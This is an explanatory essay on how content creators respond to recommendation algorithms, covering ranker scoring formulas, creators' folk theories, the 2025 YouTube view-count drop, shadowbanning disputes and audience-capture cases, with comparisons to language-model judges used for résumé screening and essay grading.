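# How creators adapt to recommendation algorithms, and what this shows about people judged by AI

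## How algorithms score people and how people can respond

Recommendation algorithms choose which posts, videos and articles a platform shows each user, and in what order. Creators, the people and organisations that make this material, depend on those choices for their audience and often for their income. Platforms keep most of the rules secret, but creators see how each item performs and change the next one in response.

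Many people outside the media are now in a similar position to creators. Employers run job applications through AI, teachers and journals try it on essays and manuscripts, and companies use software to supervise staff. These systems, like recommendation algorithms, are AI judges, meaning automated systems whose score helps decide what a person gets, such as reach, a job interview, a grade or a penalty. Creators have lived with AI judges for well over a decade. How much their experience applies to applicants, students and employees depends on how similarly the different judges arrive at their scores.

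### How a ranker works

A platform holds far more material than any user could look at. Software first picks out a set of candidates, and then the ranker, the part of the system that scores items and decides who sees them, puts the candidates in order. Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak (2026), in *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?*, a study of Twitter, write the score of item i for viewer c as a probability:

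s(i, c) = P(c engages with i | the platform shows i to c)

The vertical bar means "given that". Engagement is whatever viewers do that a platform can count, such as clicks, watch time, likes, comments and shares. The platform estimates the probability from the item's topic and popularity, the creator's past popularity and the viewer's own history, then shows items from highest score to lowest. Mummalaneni and colleagues note that platforms use engagement as a stand-in because they typically cannot measure what viewers get out of an item.

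Each score is for one item and one viewer, so a single video has as many scores as it has potential viewers. Scores matter only in comparison with each other, so a creator can move up in a feed only by passing another creator. If a platform raised every creator's scores equally, the order would stay the same.

In practice platforms predict several kinds of engagement separately and add them up with weights. X, the former Twitter, gives this formula in the May 2026 description of its "For You" feed:

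score = Σ weight(a) × P(a)

The sum runs over the actions a that a viewer might take. X's model predicts fifteen of them, including liking, replying, reposting, lingering on the post and following its author. Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights, so they lower a post's ranking.

The weights can matter as much as the predictions. In an invented example, a like counts 1, a reply 10 and a report −50. Post A has a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a report, so it scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.15. Post B is more provocative, with chances of 4%, 3% and 0.2%, and ranks higher with a score of 0.04 + 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.24. If the platform cuts the weight of a reply to 2, A scores 0.07 and B scores zero, so B's creator loses reach without changing anything. Facebook made the best-known real change of this kind in 2018, when it introduced a point system that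 valued comments and shares far above likes.

Other platforms describe much the same procedure. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* (updated June 2026), a lightweight model narrows the available posts to about 500, and a fuller set of models then scores and orders them. One of the main predictions is how likely the user is to scroll past a post. According to a 2024 TikTok guide, its system combines the chances that a user will like, share, comment on or skip a video into one score. In *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking*, Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) explain that LinkedIn's ranker predicts whether a member will stay on a post beyond a set time and whether the member will like, comment on or share it. Most platforms then adjust the list by rule. For example, X lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author, and TikTok replaces videos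 that are too similar to each other.

YouTube puts more emphasis on whether viewers were glad they watched. It sorts its signals into three groups: appeal (whether people chose the video or ignored it), engagement (whether they stayed) and satisfaction (whether they enjoyed it). It measures enjoyment partly through viewer surveys. YouTube tells creators to ask whether the audience likes their work instead of whether the algorithm does. That advice is sound insofar as the ranker uses audience reactions, but YouTube still decides which reactions to count and how heavily.

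### Language models inside rankers

By 2026, some recommendation algorithms used large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or their designs, but most of the scores still predicted the same things as before. X built its ranker on the neural-network design of Grok-1, a language model from its sister company xAI. The ranker takes a user's history of likes, replies and shares and still outputs a list of engagement probabilities. *GenRec* (2026) describes a Netflix ranker built on a pre-trained language model, with an added component that scores a large set of candidates in a single pass. The paper also lists related systems at YouTube, at Spotify for podcasts and at the Chinese video platform Kuaishou.

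LinkedIn's engineers have published the most detailed account of the strengths and weaknesses of language models at ranking posts. Before their current ranker, they tried one that turned everything about a post into text and ended with a question such as "Will the member click on this post?" They trained the model to answer yes or no and used the strength of the "yes" as the probability of a click. This ranker never beat the existing system with real users. It did well on posts from strangers, but it handled numbers such as like counts poorly, and text could not easily convey how close two members were. Hertel and colleagues found that the ranker that replaced both still relied on a post's existing popularity as a crucial input, which a member's own history could not supply.

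LinkedIn still uses language models in supporting roles. *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed Using Causal Language Models* describes one, a version of Meta's LLaMA 3, that selects 2,000 candidate posts from several million using only text. Another condenses each member's profile into a set of numbers that the ranker uses, which helps most for members with little history. In November 2026 LinkedIn also explained a model that matches posts from outside a member's network to a generated summary of the member, based on factors such as topic, job title, industry and seniority (Hutchinson, 2026, *LinkedIn explains its improved content recommendation system*).

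*Tokens are All You Need* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a YouTube ranking method that compresses an AI model's numerical description of a video's content into a short string of codes. The first code marks a broad cluster, such as jazz videos, and later codes narrow it down. The ranker applies what it learns about one video to others with the same opening codes, so it can use data from similar videos to rank a new upload before it has much of an audience. When the engineers replaced individual video identifiers with these codes in the homepage ranker, overall metrics stayed flat, while click-through measures of freshness rose slightly, by between 0.59% and 1.11%. For creators, this means that a video's subject and style affect its reach from the first hours, before its own viewers have supplied much evidence.

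### How a language-model judge works

A language-model judge is a large language model used to read and score a person's text, speech or file. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), a framework for screening résumés, uses a typical setup. The model receives a prompt containing a description of the task, a list of criteria, a few example résumés with their ratings, and the résumé to be scored. It returns a score and an explanation, without being retrained for the job.

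The scoring procedure can be much shorter. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) audited fourteen models for racial bias by telling each model to act as a hiring manager, giving it one job posting and one candidate profile, and allowing it to answer only "yes" for a phone interview or "no". A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, so its decision here is the most likely word.

LinkedIn's abandoned ranker also produced a yes or a no, but LinkedIn trained it on records of what members had done, so each answer was a forecast that later clicks could confirm or refute. Models that judge résumés usually lack this kind of check. According to Castleman (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, many organisations screen with general-purpose models they have not adapted, and outsiders find it hard to check the results because few collections of résumés come with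 a known correct ranking. Castleman built such a collection and found that many models could not consistently pick the résumé of the better-qualified candidate.

Essay grading follows the same pattern, with a rubric in place of the job requirements. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) studies how to get a fixed model to apply a human-written rubric and scale as its writers intended. Some systems score each dimension of the rubric separately and combine the marks. This resembles a ranker's weighted sum, except that the marks measure qualities of the text instead of an audience's probable reactions.

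A model's verdict on the same person can also vary from one run to the next. Developers can set a model's "temperature" to zero so that it always chooses the likeliest word, which should produce identical answers to identical questions. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* treats answers at that setting as fixed. But answers can differ between calls even then, so *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tested each of 210 résumés 20 times on each of four models at temperature zero, for a total of 16,800 evaluations. If the answers do differ, an applicant near the borderline may pass or fail by luck.

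### Gaming, improvement and opacity

People can raise a score in two ways. Gaming means raising it without improving the quality that the score should measure, as when a learner driver memorises the examiner's usual route. Improvement means raising it by improving that quality, as when the learner practises until she can drive safely on any road. An AI judge is opaque when the people it scores cannot see its criteria or weights, much as a borrower may learn that a bank refused a loan because of a credit score but not what went into the score.

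Real cases often fall between gaming and improvement. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote up the same candidates in several styles and layouts, discarding any version that changed the evidence of competence. Across six set-ups of openly available models, they found that a screener able to pick out stronger candidates could still change its decisions when only the presentation changed. An applicant who polishes a truthful résumé to suit such a screener is gaming it under the definition above, but she has deceived nobody, and a human recruiter might well appreciate the clarity.

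YouTube suggests that a creator could change the title of a video from "In-depth analysis of economics in the coffee market" to "Why Is Your Coffee So Expensive?" More people will probably click on the same video. Whether that counts as gaming depends on what the score is for. If the score should measure viewers' satisfaction, the new title serves that purpose as long as the people it attracts enjoy the video.

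Two social scientists described the general problem in the 1970s. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for purposes of control. The familiar version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is a later rewording. The psychologist Donald Campbell went further in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). Campbell's law holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more it comes under pressure to be corrupted, and the more it distorts the process it should monitor. One of his examples was school testing. Once high scores become the aim of teaching, they become a worse measure of what pupils know, and the teaching suffers too.

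Goodhart's law implies that clicks may be a decent guide to viewers' enjoyment until creators start writing titles to win clicks. Campbell's law implies that the videos themselves may also get worse. Neither law predicts how much people will respond by gaming the score and how much by improving their work. Formal models of gaming address that question mathematically.

### Five features on which AI judges differ

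Five features of an AI judge plausibly shape that response: how often the person sees a score, how easily they can try again, whether viewers' reactions affect the score, how much the person knows about the criteria, and how severe the penalty is for being caught. Each body of evidence below, from interviews with creators to field data on hiring, concerns at least one of these features.

People can learn from frequent scores. A YouTube creator can use the platform's analytics to see where in a video viewers stopped watching. A job applicant may be told only that they were rejected, or hear nothing, even when the software has given the employer written reasons.

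People can experiment more freely when a failed attempt does them little harm. YouTube says it uses fresh data for each video, so one failed experiment need not hold back a channel, although a long run of unpopular videos can. A job applicant usually gets one attempt at a given vacancy, and a student one at a given exam. But if an employer screens with a general-purpose model that it hasn't adapted, an applicant who can guess which model it is can test as many drafts on it as she likes before applying.

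A ranking algorithm learns from viewers, so a creator who adapts to it is partly adapting to people, including their weakness for outrage or suspense. When a language model judges an applicant, there are no viewers to lose interest if the substance is thin, so the applicant only has to sway the model.

People judged by algorithms know the criteria to varying degrees. Twitter once published its actual weights, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted that platforms change such weights often and that publishing them might help people game the system. When X released new code in January 2026, the weights appeared to be missing, according to *Code of X's Algorithm Published* from Leibniz-HBI, a media research institute in Hamburg. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher there, added that preferences programmers had once written into the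 code were now inside a trained model, where readers of the code cannot find them. Creators may not even learn that something has changed. Some documented sharp falls in viewing after YouTube made undisclosed changes in August 2025, as PPC Land's *YouTube's hidden controls* (2026) recounts. Job applicants and students often know more about the stated criteria, since a job advertisement lists requirements and a teacher may hand out the rubric. But they cannot see how the model applies them, and Chen and Xiao's results suggest that layout and wording can also count.

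Creators often face little penalty when they are caught misleading people. Ranking algorithms have no rule against misleading titles, and viewers may simply click away. The penalties are greater for breaking a platform's rules, as when TikTok removes videos that violate its guidelines and keeps others out of its recommendations. By contrast, a job applicant can be rejected after an employer catches one lie, and a student can be removed from a course after a university finds them guilty of cheating once.

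## Interviews and fieldwork on what creators believe about ranking

To decide what to make next, creators need some explanation of why one post does well and another does not. Most piece one together from their own results and what other creators tell them. Researchers call this a folk theory, an informal explanation of how an algorithm works. People act on folk theories whether or not they are true, so a ranker's influence on creators depends partly on what they believe about it.

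### Where the idea came from

Early research on folk theories of algorithms concerned ordinary Facebook users. Eslami and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, studied 40 of them and found that 62.5% did not know an algorithm was choosing the posts in their feeds. Some had attributed what they saw to the habits or intentions of friends and relatives. For *First I "like" it, then I hide it* (2016), researchers interviewed 40 Facebook users before, during and after showing them alternative versions of their feeds, and recorded ten folk theories. One version included "seams", visible hints about how the automatic selection worked.

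Bucher (2016), in *The algorithmic imaginary*, studied what makes people notice an algorithm. Over nine months Bucher searched Twitter for remarks about Facebook's algorithm, then questioned 25 of the people who had made them. Most had noticed it when it seemed to go wrong. One New Yorker who voted Democrat complained that her feed showed her conservative news, celebrity gossip and her ex-boyfriend. Bucher's term "algorithmic imaginary" covers the ways people imagine, perceive and experience algorithms, and what those ideas lead them to do. On this account, people's beliefs also help shape the algorithm, because people who click differently on the basis of a theory change the data the ranker learns from.

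For *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (2018), DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25 about Facebook, Twitter or Instagram. They wrote each factor a participant mentioned on a card, then asked the participant to arrange the cards to show how the platform decides who sees a post. Most participants combined several sources of information, some from the platform and some from outside it, and some gave up their theories more readily than others. The researchers adopted a principle from cognitive science that a folk theory needs to be useful more than correct.

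That principle explains how false theories can last. Suppose a creator posts at six in the evening because she thinks the algorithm favours that hour. She may do well simply because her viewers are home from work. Her theory will work until she gains an audience in another time zone.

### How creators build their theories

Professional creators have more reason than ordinary users to work out how ranking operates, and more data to do it with. For *Creator-friendly Algorithms*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 14 people who earned money from Korean-language YouTube channels, half of them full time. In interviews of up to two hours, participants opened their channel analytics and talked through past results. They spoke of being "blessed" by the algorithm when views jumped and "doomed" when a channel went quiet. Choi and colleagues describe a cycle in which a creator forms an expectation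 of the algorithm, makes a video to fit it, attributes the result to the algorithm, and revises the expectation before the next video.

A video's view count is hard to interpret. One participant had made similar videos, and one passed a million views while another did poorly. She reasoned that since the content was the same, only the algorithm could explain the difference. But a ranker compares each video with whatever else it could show each viewer that day, and early reactions affect later predictions, so two nearly identical videos can get very different numbers of views without any change in the rules.

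Some creators run experiments. Another of Choi's participants guessed that the algorithm would reward a light topic, an entertaining title and a thumbnail (the still image that advertises a video) showing her face. She made an eating video with all three, but it did not get the views she expected. If it had, she would not have known which of the three had worked. To find out, she would have had to change one thing at a time and repeat the test over many videos, which would have taken weeks of work for each answer. Still, she could check her guess against a result, which most job applicants cannot do.

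Creators also learn from each other. Sophie Bishop studied beauty vloggers and, in *Managing Visibility on YouTube through Algorithmic Gossip* (2019), used "algorithmic gossip" to describe the theories and tactics that creators work out together and share in the hope of steadier visibility and income. Bishop did not mean the term as an insult. Pooling experience can keep creators from reading too much into one person's bad luck, but it can also spread a mistaken theory.

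Gallagher and Pecoraro Hernandez (2025), in *Algorithmic Anthropomorphizing, Platform Gossip, and Backlashes*, analysed 144 posts that mentioned algorithms on r/NewTubers, a Reddit forum for people starting out on YouTube. Many posters wrote about the algorithm as if it were a person with intentions. Others objected, saying that it was a technical system and that newcomers should worry about the quality of their videos.

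Other creators pay for advice. In a 2020 article, Bishop described self-styled "algorithmic experts" who sell YouTube creators theories about how to gain visibility. The clearest evidence of how this kind of advice changes a finished video comes from a German public broadcaster, where researchers logged about 1,200 hours observing the making of a series of social-science videos for YouTube from January 2022 to January 2024. Three academics ran the editorial side, and two of them were also conducting the research, so they had both a close view of the disagreements they recorded and a stake in them.

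In a three-day workshop, five consultants explained YouTube's algorithm to the academics and gave them three pieces of advice based on that explanation. The first was to aim at a small group already interested in social science while keeping books, theory names and other signs of academia off the screen. The academics found this contradictory, and a day spent inventing ideal viewers did little to change that. The other two were to start each video from an everyday need and to promise viewers a benefit before explaining anything.

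The academics followed much of this advice. They simplified the language and rewrote titles and thumbnails around everyday problems. They turned a planned explanation of habitus, Pierre Bourdieu's term for the way social position forms a person's tastes and habits, into an answer to why people love what they have. They also concluded that some theories would not fit the new format, and chose easier ones. They had misgivings, but continued funding depended on meeting visibility targets. YouTube's ranker affected these videos only through the consultants' beliefs about it, which came partly from YouTube's public statements.

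Creators do not necessarily understand the algorithm better with experience. A participant with about eight years on YouTube told Choi and colleagues that the algorithm was inconsistent and creators like her felt they understood it no better than before. *Learning the algorithm: Responsibilization and the limits of agency on YouTube* (*New Media & Society*, July 2026) notes that creators put great effort into working out the system, and that researchers have recorded their theories and tactics but paid less attention to structural questions. Responsibilization is a sociological term for making individuals answer for outcomes they only partly control.

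### How beliefs change what creators make

Timing is one of the first things creators change. In *Why Can't Black Women Just Be?*, Williams, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten Black women and non-binary people who make TikTok videos, whom they call "Black femme" creators. Several believed they had to post regularly, and one said this meant at least once or twice a day. Another said that choosing the hour and the caption made her anxious about posting at all. On YouTube, one of Choi's participants took three months off, felt on her return that the algorithm had abandoned her channel, and regretted taking the break. Her channel could have suffered even without a rule against breaks, because a ranker that predicts what people will watch from what they have watched lately would probably give a lower score to a channel they had not seen for three months.

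Beliefs about ranking also affect which subjects creators cover. Many of Choi's participants chose trending topics because they expected the algorithm to favour them. After a hit, they changed the video's title and thumbnail to prolong its popularity, or made a series of similar videos, a habit that can lead to audience capture. One creator stopped posting about subjects such as LGBTQ life, thinking that YouTube preferred uncontroversial videos because they can carry more kinds of advertising. Another believed that his educational videos had less chance of success than addictive, entertaining ones.

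Some of the TikTok creators changed how they looked. One noticed more likes and followers when she wore false eyelashes, and another thought her videos did better when she had straight hair or a wig than when she wore braids. A non-binary creator "played up" femininity on camera and dressed more androgynously elsewhere. Some creators added #BlackTikTok and similar hashtags to reach Black viewers, while others left them off because they feared restriction or wanted a wider audience.

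Williams and colleagues conclude that TikTok's algorithm favours narrow stereotypes of Black women. Their interviews are good evidence that the creators feel this pressure and respond to it. The interviews can't show how much of the pressure comes from the algorithm and how much from the audience, because a system trained on viewers' reactions would reproduce viewers' prejudices even if it had no information about a creator's race. This distinction matters a great deal for fixing the problem, though it may matter little to a creator deciding whether to wear a wig.

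Creators also adapt to moderation, the removal or restriction of posts that break a platform's rules. Creators who think that software searches their captions and speech for forbidden words use substitutes, such as "unalive" for "kill" or "le$bean" for "lesbian". For *You Can (Not) Say What You Want* (2023), Ella Steen, Kathryn Yurechko and Daniel Klug interviewed 19 TikTok creators about this coded vocabulary, often called algospeak. The creators tried to predict how the software would treat a video, then chose words that would get past it while still letting the intended viewers find and understand the video. Most saw themselves as avoiding unjust restrictions on legitimate subjects.

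A creator who always writes "unalive" never learns whether writing "suicide" would have lost her any viewers, and one who posts every day never learns whether skipping a day would have. Theories about what to avoid are harder to disprove than theories about what to do, because people who believe them stop collecting the evidence that could refute them.

Creators do not act on every belief about reach. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (Shim and Jhaver, 2026) surveyed 584 creators about an imagined post on which ten of 100 comments subtly belittled the creator's identity. On a seven-point scale, participants rated replying highest for help from recommendation algorithms (4.58), followed by ignoring the comments (4.23) and deleting them (4.05). They also tended to think the hostile comments themselves would increase a post's reach.

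Yet creators who saw more algorithmic benefit in replying to hateful comments were not significantly more willing to reply (standardised coefficient 0.075, p = 0.085). Willingness was about three times as strongly linked to the belief that a reply would improve their public image, and it was also linked to expected emotional safety. The survey therefore gives little support to the idea that creators answer hateful comments for the sake of reach. However, it asked about intentions in an invented case, and people may not admit to profiting from abuse. An earlier study by Shim and Jhaver found that some creators believed algorithms favoured toxic comments, and that people with this belief might leave such comments up.

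Other creators stop trying to tailor their videos to the algorithm. One of Choi's participants made music playlists to his own taste and avoided trending songs, and another kept to cosmetics reviews because she feared losing her channel's identity. A third had once watched the algorithm closely because YouTube advertising was his only income. By the time of the interview, companies were paying him to make videos, so low view counts no longer troubled him.

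### Who the interviews leave out

These studies provide little evidence of how common any belief or tactic is. Choi and colleagues recruited creators who already thought the algorithm had affected their work, so it is unsurprising that all 14 reported at least a small "blessing". Williams and colleagues turned away 20 of their 30 applicants because they either had no experience of shadowbanning, in which a platform reduces an account's reach without telling its owner, or had started posting within the previous six months. Interviews with the remaining ten can show how shadowbanning feels and how creators respond to it, but not how many Black creators have experienced it.

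This research includes almost no creators who gave up. Choi's participants had to have been running an active channel for over a year and earning money from it. If 80 of 100 surviving creators posted every day and credited their survival to it, but 80 of every 100 who quit had also posted every day, the habit would not explain why some survived. People who left may also have had different theories, less money to fall back on, or less willingness to change their work. The posts on r/NewTubers include beginners, many of whom will not last, but only those who chose to write.

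In the workshop after their interviews, Choi and colleagues asked 12 participants to design remedies. The participants suggested updating the algorithm, giving creators some control over it, evaluating videos better, and helping creators with stress. These ideas indicate what creators find hardest about being ranked, whether or not their explanations of the ranking are correct.

### A theory put to the test: YouTube views in 2025

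Outsiders can rarely check a folk theory against events, because platforms keep the relevant facts private. An exception came in August 2025, when many YouTube creators saw their view counts fall sharply. The gaming channel Skill Up put the drop at about 30%, and another creator, Jacob Geller, said about a dozen others had told him they had the same problem at the same time.

Most early explanations blamed YouTube. Creators suspected a change to the recommendation algorithm on August 13, the day YouTube began using AI to estimate the ages of American users. Some suspected Restricted Mode, an optional filter that schools and libraries often switch on. Josh Strife Hayes found that it hid 14 of his 30 most recent videos, though YouTube had not marked any of them as restricted in his creator account. PPC Land's *YouTube creators report significant view drops following undisclosed algorithm changes*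 presented the algorithm change as fact, and the outlet's 2026 account of YouTube's "hidden controls" repeated the claim.

The creators' own figures soon counted against that explanation. Hayes found that views on computers had dropped while views on phones, tablets and televisions held steady. He then collected data from 80 other channels and noticed that advertising income had not fallen along with views, according to EarlyGame's *YouTubers report less views and YouTube is to blame*. Another channel, Bellular News, calculated that its views per like had fallen from 26.4 to 15.36, which is a 42% drop in counted views if the number of likes stayed the same. A real loss of audience should have reduced likes and income too.

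YouTube replied on September 14 that Restricted Mode accounted for only a small fraction of views and was not causing the drop, and that it had checked for technical faults and confirmed its viewing systems were working correctly. According to PPC Land's *YouTube clarifies view drops amid algorithm concerns*, YouTube suggested that channels might be returning to normal after a hit, or that viewers might be changing their habits at the end of summer, watching other channels, or using ad blockers, which could make view counts less accurate. Many creators were unconvinced, and one commented on the announcement that YouTube had clearly changed the algorithm.

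Ad blockers probably caused the drop in view counts. When someone watches a video, the player sends small background messages that record the playback. On August 11, the volunteers who maintain EasyList, a set of filters that many ad blockers use, added a rule that blocked one of these messages. The video still played, but YouTube might not count the view. Geerling (2025), a technology creator, reported in *Digging deeper into YouTube's view count discrepancy* that his views had fallen by 40 to 50% in a month while his advertising revenue stayed flat. One would expect this if the uncounted viewers had already been blocking ads.

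EasyList disabled its rule on September 10. A related filter list for the ad blocker uBlock added a similar rule that day and withdrew it on September 17, according to dates the company AdGuard gave in TechRadar's *Google says adblockers caused YouTube views count to drop*. By September 19 Geerling's desktop views were roughly back to their level before August 10. Search Engine Journal's *YouTube View Drops Likely Tied To Ad-Block List Change* reports that YouTube's liaison to creators said the change "wasn't on YouTube's side" and pointed to the ad-blocker explanation as the most common one. YouTube never published data that would settle the matter, but the drop began when the rule appeared, affected the devices where people run such filters, did not reduce advertising income, and ended after the rules were gone.

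The creators had measured a real change but were wrong about its cause. They corrected the mistake within about five weeks by comparing devices, pooling results and reading a public list of filters. Few folk theories get such a test, because this one depended on records that YouTube did not control. The episode may also have had effects that nobody measured. Geerling wondered whether the ranker would recommend channels less because it counted fewer of their views, and whether sponsors who pay by view count would offer them less.

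### Whether to believe platforms that deny suppression

In the view-count episode, creators doubted a platform's denial that was probably true. Kelley Cotter has argued that platforms' denials deserve less trust than they usually get. In *"Shadowbanning is not a thing"* (2021), Cotter interviewed 17 Instagram influencers and studied their public dispute with the company over whether it secretly limited their posts. Cotter calls the company's conduct "black box gaslighting". Because outsiders know that a platform understands its own algorithm, its denial can make people doubt what they have seen and can discredit their criticism. The argument concerns who gets to decide which complaints are credible when one side holds all the records, and it does not depend on every complaint of shadowbanning being correct.

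Twitter said in July 2018 that it did not shadowban, which it defined as secretly making someone's posts undiscoverable to everyone but their author. It added that it ranked posts and placed those from people it considered bad-faith actors lower. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said in 2020 that shadowbanning was "not a thing". In a 2021 post he acknowledged that Instagram had not always done enough to explain why it took posts down or which posts it would recommend.

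Much of the disagreement about shadowbanning comes from its definition. The denials may well be true in Twitter's strict sense, but most creators mean more broadly that a platform shows their posts to fewer people without saying so, and platforms have done that. In December 2019 the German news site netzpolitik.org published TikTok rules that told moderators to limit the reach of videos by people they thought vulnerable to bullying, including disabled people. TikTok said the rule had been a blunt, temporary measure against bullying and was no longer in force. In December 2022 the journalist Bari Weiss published internal Twitter screenshots in which accounts carried labels such as "Do Not Amplify" and "Trends Blacklist".

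It is still hard to tell whether a particular creator has been restricted. One of the TikTok creators whom Williams and colleagues interviewed asked friends to look for her page, and took it as proof of a shadowban when some of them could not find her videos. This is a reasonable check on whether an account appears in search, but it doesn't show how often TikTok recommends the videos to strangers, and most creators worry more about losing those recommendations. A fall in reach alone is very weak evidence of a restriction, as the view-count episode illustrates.

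A platform can tell each creator whether it is limiting their posts. In December 2022 Instagram began letting professional accounts check whether their posts were eligible for recommendation to non-followers. The European Union's Digital Services Act goes further and requires platforms to give users a specific reason when they demote a post for breaking the rules. In July 2024 a court in Amsterdam found that X had not properly explained to Danny Mekić, a Dutch user, why it had restricted his account.

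## Case histories and channel studies of audience capture

Audience capture is the drift of a creator's content, and sometimes views or personality, toward what the audience rewards. Many of the YouTube creators whom Choi and colleagues interviewed repeated whatever had done well, and some of the TikTok creators changed how they looked to keep viewers. After years of this, a channel can end up far from where it started. Most of the evidence for audience capture comes from the histories of individual creators, in which it is easy to see that a channel changed but hard to establish why.

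### Where the term came from

Media researchers once used "audience capture" for the methods broadcasters use to measure and keep an audience. The newer sense refers to an audience's influence over a performer. Jurg, Tuters and Picone (2024) trace both meanings in *Alex, DO NOT BACKPEDAL ON SANDY HOOK!*. They report that Eric Weinstein, a mathematician who founded a loose group of commentators called the Intellectual Dark Web, claims to have coined the newer one. Sam Harris, a former member of the group, later applied the term to the talk-show host Dave Rubin, another former member, who Harris thought had become afraid of offending his right-wing viewers.

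The blogger Gurwinder Bhogal made a stronger claim in *The Perils of Audience Capture* (2022). He accepts that creators often repeat what sells as a business decision, but he thinks a partly unconscious process also changes who they are. People form their sense of themselves partly by imagining how others see them, which the sociologist Charles Cooley called the looking-glass self. Family and friends usually give people a fairly sensible picture of themselves, but creators get theirs from a crowd of strangers, who pay most attention to outlandish behaviour. Creators exaggerate, and the exaggeration becomes their brand, until anything milder feels fake to both them and their viewers. Gurwinder argues that by then the persona has replaced the creator's original self.

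Gurwinder supports this with psychological findings, such as the tendency of people in virtual worlds to act like their assigned avatars, and with examples from politics. None of this evidence tracks a creator's self-image over time, and some of the examples have simpler explanations. He describes how Maajid Nawaz, a British campaigner against extremism, moved toward theories about a secret New World Order, lost his radio show, and told followers that their subscriptions were now his family's only income. Someone in that position has a financial reason to please subscribers, whether or not his identity has changed.

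### The case of Nicholas Perry

Gurwinder's main example is Nicholas Perry, who trained as a violinist and began posting on YouTube in 2014 under the name Nikocado Avocado. His early videos showed him playing music and living as a vegan. In 2016 he gave up veganism and turned to mukbang, in which the host eats a large meal while talking to the camera. His first attempt drew about 50,000 views within a couple of weeks. According to Gurwinder, commenters then dared Perry to eat more, and he set himself bigger and bigger challenges until he was eating a fast-food restaurant's entire menu in one sitting. By 2022 he had more than six million subscribers across six channels. He had also gained a great deal of weight, and the mild-mannered violinist had become loud and abrasive on screen. Gurwinder thought Perry could not escape his situation.

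In September 2024 Perry posted a video called "Two Steps Ahead", in which he appeared about 250 pounds (110 kg) lighter. According to The New Daily (2024), he had posted only pre-recorded videos for two years while losing the weight in secret, and he called this the greatest social experiment of his life. Viewers who thought his health was declining had been watching old recordings, and in May 2024 he had told them that his attempt to lose weight had failed.

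In 2021, a year before Gurwinder's essay, Perry told MEL Magazine that his Nikocado persona was "all completely scripted" and that he exaggerated everything for clicks. After the 2024 video, he told the New York Times, in an interview that Deccan Herald reprinted, that he had spent several years fooling viewers as part of a plot.

Perry's own account may also be unreliable, because he makes a living by surprising people, and a story of total control is more flattering than one about a man who overate for strangers' approval. The recordings cover two years out of about eight, and the weight gain was real. In 2019 he had said that mukbang was very unhealthy and that he planned to make it for only "a couple more years". The case therefore supports a narrower claim than Gurwinder's, that Perry's videos followed what viewers rewarded and did serious harm to his body, whether or not he ever lost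 track of who he was. He also managed to stop, although viewers rewarded that too, with over 26 million views in 48 hours for the video revealing his weight loss.

### Four explanations that look alike

Perry's channel would have looked much the same whether he had changed or was acting. When a channel or genre drifts toward what viewers reward, there are at least four possible explanations, and each would leave different evidence.

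| Explanation | What happens | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed views | The creator comes to believe in or enjoy what the audience rewards | The creator holds the same views off camera and keeps them when they stop paying |
| Performance | The creator plays a part | Private statements differ from public ones, and the part ends when it stops paying |
| Survival | Creators who already fit the audience stay, and others quit | Individual channels barely change, but the mix of channels does |
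| Changed audience | New viewers replace old ones | Records of individual viewers show who arrived and who left, and when |

Creators can perform for viewers without giving them what they want. One Indian YouTuber interviewed for *Decolonial Discourse in Postcolonial Contexts* (2026) invented a recurring caricature of a blindly loyal party supporter. He uses the character to explore how partisans might twist his videos, which helps him deflect their anger. Someone who saw only a clip of the character might think he had become a partisan himself.

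A genre can change because some kinds of channels close more often than others, even if no creator changes their videos. Suppose 50 calm political channels and 50 angry ones start in the same year, and half of the calm channels and a fifth of the angry ones close within a year. That leaves 25 calm and 40 angry channels, so the angry share has risen from 50% to about 62%.

A creator who changes direction can attract a new audience that then seems to have caused the change. If a comedian turns to politics for personal reasons, political viewers will arrive and fill the comments with demands for more. Anyone who reads the comments a year later may conclude that those viewers pushed the comedian into politics.

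### What commenters demanded of Alex Jones and Russell Brand

Alex Jones, an American broadcaster, spent years telling his audience that the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School, in which 20 children died, was a hoax. By 2017 the claim was putting him at legal and financial risk, and he had dropped much of his coverage of it. That June he partly took it back in a television interview with Megyn Kelly. Jurg and colleagues closely read 1,423 comments that mentioned Sandy Hook, from an archive of about 1.8 million that viewers left on his YouTube channel in 2017.

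Some fans called Jones a sell-out and a flip-flopper. Others complained that they had spent countless hours on their own research, as Jones had often urged, and that he was now throwing it away. Jurg and colleagues compare them to fans of a fictional series who object when its writers contradict earlier episodes. These fans wanted Jones to stay true to his rebellious character and to the story they had helped to build.

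The comments are an example of audience pressure, but Jones was moving away from what these fans wanted. These fans were also a small minority, since the comments the researchers read made up fewer than one in a thousand. Jurg and colleagues did not measure whether the complaints affected later broadcasts. YouTube removed the channel in August 2018.

Russell Brand, a British comedian, moved in the direction his commenters favoured. *‘Conspiracy theories should be called spoiler alerts’* (2024) compares comments on 20 of his videos, one from each of the ten weeks before 16 January 2022 and the ten weeks after. One of the first ten videos was about Covid-19, and eight of the last ten were. Covid was already the most common theme in the most-liked comments before Brand made it his main subject. It came up even under unrelated videos, such as one about chemicals in fast food.

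This order of events fits the idea that viewers led Brand. However, Covid was a dominant news story that winter, and commenters on many channels were probably bringing it up. The study has no comparison channel to show whether Brand's viewers were unusual.

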